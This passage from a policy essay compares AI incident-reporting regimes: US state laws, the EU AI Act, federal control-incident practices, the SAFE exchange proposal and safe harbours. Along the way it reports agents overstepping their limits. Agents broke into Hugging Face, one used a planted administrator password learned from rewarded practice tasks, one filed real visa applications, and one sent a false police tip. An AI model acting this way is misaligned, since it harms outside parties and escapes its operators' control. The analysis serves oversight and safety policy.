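Those penalties encourage companies to file, but the same officials may use what the companies write. New York's office must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, and California's can share them with other state agencies and the federal government. Neither state's reporting rules include a safe harbour like the one for pilots, so a developer's lawyers will want to word its short and plain statement very carefully.

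The two laws allow officials to share reports with other parts of government, but neither lists other developers among the recipients. Neither law requires officials to warn developers about a common hazard, as NHTSA did when driverless cars kept obstructing emergency services. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests a secure channel for states to exchange the reports, but the reports would still go only to officials.

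The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois will introduce similar requirements at the start of 2027 and add independent audits. A company working in all three states could therefore have to report the same incident three times without its competitors learning the details.

### What the states will publish

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

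In an entry, the office might say that it reviewed three cases of deception, two of them during internal use. Company B could not design a test from that. NASA, by contrast, publishes the pilots' accounts themselves. If California's officials apply the threshold to other incidents as they did to the Hugging Face breach, their first report may include very few incidents.

New York's yearly reports, which start in 2028, could be more useful. Besides the anonymised totals, they must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could describe a planted-password test without naming the company that devised it, subject to the same limits on trade secrets and security, but the law leaves that choice to the office.

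The yearly reports will also come out more slowly than leading models are replaced. If incidents occur evenly throughout the year, they will take about six months on average to appear in a yearly report, and the earliest will take a year. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about three months after previewing its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose developers replace their models every three months and, as in the earlier example, half of all faults survive each replacement. A lesson that arrives after six months will apply to only a quarter of the faults it might have prevented. After a year, that falls to about 6%. The survival rate is invented, and OpenAI's two releases do not establish a standard interval. Faults could also last much longer if developers reuse the training tasks that caused them. Even so, a yearly report would come far too late to warn a developer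 that is running its preview now.

### The EU's two sets of rules

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report "serious incidents" to the authorities of the member state where the incidents occurred. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an incident qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

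The reporting deadline is two days for disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other reportable incidents. Near misses do not have to be reported. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and an AI model does not become one simply by being powerful, so the article would not ordinarily cover a developer's hacking test or company A's coding agent.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They must report to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

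That duty is binding, but the code of practice that sets out how to fulfil it is voluntary. A developer that does not sign the code must still report incidents and show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories keep the deadlines of two, ten and 15 days and add a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

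The code also calls for much more information than California does, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis. If a serious incident seems to be part of a pattern, the report can include data on related near misses, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that, when the code was in draft, the EU had not explained how to conduct a root-cause analysis or what evidence to use. The paper recommended that developers keep records of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. In the password case, investigators could use such records to trace the administrator's login to the log file and then to the practice tasks. A report with this information would be very useful to Company B if it had access to it.

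OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The incident seems to fit the code's category for cybersecurity breaches. If so, the code's five-day deadline would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, to 25 July. California's law did not require the company to disclose the breach.

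But GovAI points out that the EU requires neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons among developers. If OpenAI had told only the EU about the breach, Anthropic might not have known to check its own test records.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information from 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

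### Federal requests in the United States

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one online and submitted it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage quickly (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

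A few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. As Hoefer describes it, laboratories would send this information to the government. Michael's design will determine whether other developers receive any of it.

The demand for immediate disclosure is not a law, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI legislation to give it legal force. It also cannot help companies detect incidents sooner. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew about the tip.

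On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set for a task or the operator's means of overseeing it. Hoefer notes that an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event in which an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not occur.

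These definitions fit the lessons of a preview much better than the statutes do. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies. Company A's password fault would count if changing the job's settings was "significant". The version in which the customer's approval step blocked the command could count as a near miss.

The definitions leave out an important kind of failure, actions caused by prompt injection. According to National Law Review, the agencies treat these actions as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. If an attack works on several developers' agents, the developers might therefore have to report it through ordinary cybersecurity channels.

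Under the practices, companies should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and give the affected parties' response teams timelines and transcripts. They should also share lessons across the "value chain", which includes model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. This could encourage exchanges like Irregular's warning to OpenAI. However, company A's lessons may not reach company B if neither supplies the other and they have no evaluator in common.

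After making any reports the law requires, companies can voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. The agencies want these reports to explain the AI agent's unauthorised actions as well as the damage to computer systems. The explanation of the agent's actions would be the most useful part for another developer.

A National Law Review article predicts that the practices, though voluntary, will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so they may influence contracts and lawsuits. The article also advises companies to have lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay legally privileged. This is sensible advice for a company that might be sued, but it makes sharing harder, because a company that gives a privileged account to a competitor could lose the privilege.

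Federal rules could eventually replace some state reporting. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let state officials accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. The October practices are unlikely to qualify because they leave the new reports to each company's discretion. Michael's process might qualify if it sets firm requirements. New York would still require copies of the federal reports.

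NIST also plans to extend its general incident guidance to harm caused by AI malfunctions and to consider changing its advice on sharing cyber threat information. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the agency's May workshop, where the Frontier Model Forum had presented its slides, wanted common report formats and coordinated ways to share information.

The White House has pursued a separate voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to check the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by that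 date to review compliance.

These milestones concern each company's own controls. An auditor working for two of the companies might recognise the same fault in both, but the announced milestones do not require it to warn the second about what it found at the first.

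## Proposals for an incident exchange on the aviation model

Most of the incident reports that developers must send to governments are seen only by officials. Since August 2026 an industry alliance, a research centre and a prime minister have each proposed ways to share the lessons with other companies. The alliance and the prime minister cite aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and publishes them without names. An AI version would receive reports from many organisations, look for failures they have in common and tell other organisations what to check.

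### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed of these proposals is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is separate from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of it on 4 August, a week after the alliance formed. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face about three weeks earlier.

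Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of incident that members would have to report:

- An AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a system in live use after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

None of these requires a death or a billion dollars of damage, so SAFE would cover far more than California's law. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. Company A's password incident probably would too, since the agent used a login on a customer's system without permission. Under the draft, intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable", so Anthropic would have had to report its models' intrusions even though it had told the models they were in a simulation.

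Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that these would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to get past a barrier. He also thinks the software industry's usual way of disclosing flaws works poorly for agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent uses access it should not have had.

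Members would have to keep the evidence: the prompts, the agent's recorded steps, the tools it called, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness, the software through which a model sees and acts on other systems, is like a flight recorder. He also said that SAFE was modeled on NASA's scheme, but that scheme relies mainly on pilots' written reports, while flight recorders are used by accident investigators. Combining written reports with recordings could be an improvement, because analysts could check a company's account against the record, but members would have to hand over the record as well as keep it.

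The deadlines are short. A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. OpenAI waited at least ten days to notify the Australian government after identifying the Medicare breach. The member would also publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate, and give an update on its repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", a condition broad enough for a cautious legal department to delay publication for a long time.

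SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across members. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the announcement from the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, says reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, the people operating it and the suppliers. That breadth would suit the summer's break-ins, whose causes included software flaws, test set-ups and staff decisions. SAFE could also publish reusable tests, such as Company A's planted-password test, along with detection rules and recommended settings. The railway research suggests that companies act on recommendations more readily than on analyses.

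The alliance had more than 120 members by August, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models were involved in most of the agent incidents of 2026, had not joined. SAFE could still learn something about those incidents from the victims. Hugging Face, for example, could have reported the July break-in. But a victim sees only what an agent did to its own systems, so Hugging Face could not have explained how OpenAI had trained the agents or why OpenAI's staff had let the test run.

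In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

### A pilot's objection

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations development official with a commercial pilot's licence, once flew into restricted airspace by mistake. Another radio call had blocked part of a controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had permission to enter. He reported the incident to NASA. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* he explains that he trusted NASA because it could not punish him and had no commercial stake in what he said.

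He argues that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. SAFE's participants would run it, and governments could attend only as observers. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or part of the industry will control the findings, but that does not make the exchange independent of the industry as a whole.

SAFE would release findings only when it was safe to do so. Accascina asks whether this means safe for the company whose system failed, for the users still exposed or for the researchers trying to understand the flaw. A company could easily claim that an embarrassing finding was dangerous to publish. He proposes a default of "reports confidential, lessons public", with narrow, documented exceptions that expire and that others can review. The company could correct errors and point out specific risks, but it would not make the final decision.

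This is a sensible rule for most lessons from a preview. Once company A has fixed its agent, publishing the planted-password test would greatly help a small developer outside the alliance and be of little use to an attacker. A jailbreak that still works on several companies' models would be a fair exception, and someone would have to review it again when the time limit expired.

Accascina also wants bodies such as the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to help define incident categories from the start. He compares SAFE with the private management of internet addresses, which he thinks took about twenty years to gain international legitimacy. His case for involving these bodies early is reasonable, but it is more about who has a say in the exchange than how quickly a warning reaches company B.

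A reader, Justin Philip Flores, raised a more basic problem in the comments. Radar shows controllers where an aircraft is even if the pilot doesn't file a report, but SAFE would depend on companies to volunteer what happened. He asked what SAFE could offer them. Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Membership of SAFE would be optional. GovAI's brief of 18 September, by Zaheed Kara, instead recommends changes to the reporting laws of the EU and the American states:

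1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, so that developers report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

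The second recommendation would cover the settings where most of the 2026 agent incidents took place. The fourth would help owners of websites like those where Transluce could not trace visitors to a particular developer with certainty.

Compulsory reporting of near misses would be unusual. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an authority that received 20 reports of harm a year could expect 6,000 near misses.

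Whether 6,000 near misses are too many depends on how long each one takes to review. At 15 minutes each, the time an analyst typically spends on a driverless-car report, they would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one person. If an analyst had to spend two working days on each one, reading an agent's session records, the total would be 96,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 50 people. The Frontier Model Forum's worry about minor reports burying serious ones is therefore justified only if the authority plans to investigate each near miss in depth. NASA avoids having to do so by screening reports first.

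An independent investigator could ask questions that a developer would rather leave out. METR had less freedom to do this in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI chose which period METR reviewed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also called for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Such an agency would have few established methods to start with, as Wei and Heim consider AI incident investigation immature. They add that companies cooperate with the NTSB partly because they get access to information about the accident. An AI investigator could offer developers the same advantage.

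The last recommendation matters most to company B. American officials can receive a report without telling any other developer, and the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely. A duty to pass lessons on would change that. Checks on repairs would resemble INPO's visits to nuclear plants. An authority could require company A to show that its agent now passes the planted-password test, and could then send the test to other developers.

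### An earlier plan for telling rivals

Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that frontier developers report safety information to other developers as well as to governments. They objected that existing incident databases recorded harm from released systems but not near misses or risks that developers foresaw. Under their plan, company A's report would be intended for company B too, so warning company B would not depend on an official deciding to forward it.

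*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out how legislation could support the plan. A safe harbour would protect companies from liability arising from taking part, and governments would receive funding to hire people to analyse the reports and respond to them. Companies that misreported negligently or deliberately would face legal penalties, and independent auditors would help catch them. Both the safe harbour and the penalties are needed, because a safe harbour alone would also protect companies whose reports were misleading.

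### Singapore's pilot and the Paris Call

Governments have begun to discuss exchanges that cross borders. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small AI incident reporting pilot at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that willing countries and other parties would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong wanted to test this before anyone designed a larger international system.

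He pointed out that information about frontier models' safety currently comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures and near misses. Reports from these users could include what a developer leaves out. Wei and Heim found similar benefits in other industries. In one emergency department, staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others. In the password case, the customer whose approval step blocked a command might notice the near miss before company A did.

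The disadvantage is that warnings would reach other companies indirectly, and someone could remove detail at each step. If company A is in California and company B is in London, a warning might go from company A to an American agency, then to a British one, and only then to company B. A pilot in a few countries would show how much detail survives, but it would be of limited use if the countries where frontier developers are based stayed out.

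The French president's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. It states an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, and includes a promise to establish a framework for cooperation. Under its first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers agree to create a common way of evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools.

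Common standards could make warnings easier to use. If company A and company B ran their agents in compatible test environments, company B could run the planted-password test without rebuilding it. But a standard test would help with this fault only after someone had reported it, because until then nobody would know to include a stray password.

### The proposals side by side

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions drawn from research on incident reporting. They applied these to nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table applies the same dimensions to three of the new proposals, with NASA's scheme for comparison.

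| Dimension | NASA's scheme | SAFE | GovAI's recommendations | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning | Learning, with duties to repair | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots and other aviation staff, to NASA | Member organisations, to SAFE | Developers, to authorities | Participants, to one another |
| Type of incident | Safety | Mainly security | Safety, including break-ins by agents | To be agreed |
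| Level of harm | Mostly near misses and hazards | Incidents and certain near misses | Incidents and near misses | Serious incidents and near misses |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, with duties for members | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Known to NASA, which removes it | Confidential | Not among the recommendations | To be agreed |
| What happens next | Alerts, bulletins and a public database | Notices and recommendations, with some publication | Investigations, repairs and shared lessons | Exchange between participants |

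NASA's scheme differs from all three because it relies on individuals, so a pilot can report a mistake without asking the airline. In the AI proposals, the decision to report rests mainly with organisations, and an engineer whose employer doesn't want to report has no obvious way to use them. A channel for individuals would matter most in a case like the German wiki incident, in which unnamed OpenAI employees alleged pressure to keep quiet. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA for different groups of aviation workers.

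They also found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People tell a regulator less if it might fine them for what they say. They propose running separate systems, as in aviation, where the FAA handles enforcement and NASA collects confidential reports. The same division would suit GovAI's recommendations. Regulators could receive compulsory reports of serious harm, while a body with no power to punish could receive reports of near misses.

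### Candour and liability

Suppose company A's report says, "Our practice tasks rewarded the agent for using any password it found. We noticed this in March and kept the tasks." Company B's engineers would check their own practice tasks that day. But if another customer had lost a database because of the same fault, that customer's lawyer would read the second sentence as proof that company A had known about the danger and done nothing.

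In a negligence case, the injured party generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and early knowledge of the danger is some of the best evidence of that failure. The details that make the report useful to company B are also the most damaging in court. Company A's lawyers would probably cut the report to "The agent accessed a credential outside the scope of the task", and company B would learn very little from it.

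SAFE offers no formal legal protection. Its backers expect companies to take part anyway because security teams already exchange information about threats. But a company takes less legal risk in reporting an attacker's methods than in reporting that its own product broke into someone else's system. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". This is weak evidence that companies will take part, since Nvidia helped draft the proposal and three of the leading developers had not joined.

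TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". It argues that an injured party's lawyer could therefore demand the records members keep for SAFE. That is probably right, but courts can often order companies to hand over such records even if no incident exchange exists. SAFE would add to the risk mainly by making companies write an account of what went wrong and keep records they might otherwise delete.

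Legal privilege gives companies another reason to write less. According to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, whether a security firm's report stays privileged can depend on who paid the firm, whether the firm worked with anyone besides outside lawyers, and whether the company disclosed what the firm produced. A company that wanted to be safe on all three points would show the report to as few engineers as possible, even its own.

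### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour would make it less risky to report incidents candidly. The public would lose little if it covered near misses, because nobody has been hurt and so nobody loses compensation. Wei and Heim report a consensus among researchers that schemes should not punish people who report their own near misses.

Legal protection alone may not be enough to get voluntary reports. In a hypothetical example, reporting an incident costs company A $10,000 in staff time and $40,000 in expected legal costs. The report saves customers of three other developers $100,000 in expected damage per developer. Sharing has a net benefit of $250,000, but company A loses $50,000. A safe harbour that removes all the legal costs still leaves company A $10,000 worse off.

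Pilots, by contrast, gain from reporting because the FAA waives a penalty they might otherwise face. An AI scheme could offer lower fines for early reports, or give its best warnings only to companies that contributed their own. The second option would cost the government nothing, but it would conflict with Accascina's rule that lessons should be public. Under a legal duty to report near misses, which GovAI recommends, companies would have to report whether or not they gained from it. The duty would still need a safe harbour, or companies would file the vaguest reports the law allowed.

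### The case that it shields negligence

The strongest argument against a safe harbour is that accountability also prevents harm. In comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a developer's other duties. If company A knew that nothing it reported could count against it, it could file a report and leave the practice tasks unchanged.

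Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when thieves had stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. A badly drafted safe harbour could give AI developers a similar loophole.

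Giving companies a generous safe harbour is also riskier than giving one to pilots. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the crash, whereas an AI developer's customers usually bear the first losses. A large company could also have its lawyers file a vague report on every anomaly to protect itself whichever one later caused harm. Flores doubted that voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the summer's disclosures.

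Both sides have a point, but the law could resolve much of the conflict by protecting the report while leaving the underlying facts available for use in court, roughly as it does in aviation. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can use facts its investigators have gathered. The waiver for pilots who report to NASA covers FAA penalties but does not stop an injured passenger from suing. If company A's agent later deleted a database, the customer could still demand the session records and question the engineers under oath, though proving the case would be slower and more expensive without the report.

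The protection should also depend on what company A does next. It could cover a near miss reported promptly, but end if the company misled the exchange or failed to make a promised repair. GovAI's proposals for safe harbours and follow-up checks would therefore work well together. Its suggestion of testing safe harbours first is also wise, because nobody knows how much more AI developers would disclose with that protection. A trial could compare the detail in protected and unprotected reports, and count how many led another company to find the same fault.

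### One near miss in four schemes

In the earlier near miss, company A's agent drafted a command containing an administrator's password, and the customer's approval step blocked it. Suppose company A's staff find this in the preview records on a Monday, trace it to the practice tasks by Wednesday, and have a test ready by Friday.

| Scheme | Who hears first | What company B could learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
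| SAFE, if company A is a member | SAFE, by Friday | The facts, and perhaps the test | After about 30 days if company A publishes, or whenever SAFE issues a recommendation |
| SAFE, if company A is not a member | Possibly nobody | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | No date |
| GovAI's recommendations | An authority, by whatever deadline the law sets | The lesson, with its source probably removed | When the authority passes it on |
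| Singapore's pilot | A participating government or company | Whatever the participants agree to exchange | After they settle on categories and a secure channel |
| Kolt and colleagues' plan | Governments and other developers | The safety information company A reports | When company A reports it |

SAFE is the only one of these proposals with specific deadlines, but they apply mostly to company A's obligations to the exchange. It sets no comparable deadline for warning company B. SAFE's analysts might also wait for a second company to report a stray password before treating the failure as recurring, even though the first report would already help company B. Because the draft covers only certain near misses, company A could decide that a blocked command does not qualify.

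GovAI's recommendations would give company A less choice about reporting and company B less certainty about when it would receive the information. A law could fix the timing problem by giving the authority its own deadline, such as ten days to screen a near miss and send out any test that came with it. Kolt and colleagues' plan would share the information most directly, but company A would have to disclose its failure to competitors as well as officials, which makes the liability problem hardest to avoid.

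### Sharing as a condition of wider release

SAFE's deadlines, GovAI's seven recommendations and Wong's outline do not require a company to share what it found in a preview before widening the release. Company A could file its confidential report on Friday and open the agent to everyone on Saturday. OpenAI planned to widen access to GPT-6 Astra within days of releasing it to a limited set of organisations, so a public report 30 days after a failure in that first stage would have come out after the wider release.

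The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed comes closer, because it would require a federal evaluation before release. But the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. The evaluation would also test the developer's own model without requiring the developer to tell competitors what went wrong in a preview.

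A fairly simple release condition could require company A, before widening access, to give an exchange a list of the kinds of incident and near miss it had found, a test for each, and the number of tasks its agent had run. Company B would get the tests before company A released its agent to the general public. Company A would not need permission to proceed, so the exchange could not hold up releases or choose which products reached the market.

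The condition would also give companies a reason to look less carefully, because a preview that found nothing would mean less paperwork. Some might skip the preview or call it something else, so the rule would have to set a minimum length for previews and let auditors check the records. Task counts would be useful even from companies with no failures. If company A had one password misuse in 1,000 tasks and three other companies had none in 50,000, company B would know that the fault was probably rare elsewhere or that the others were missing it.
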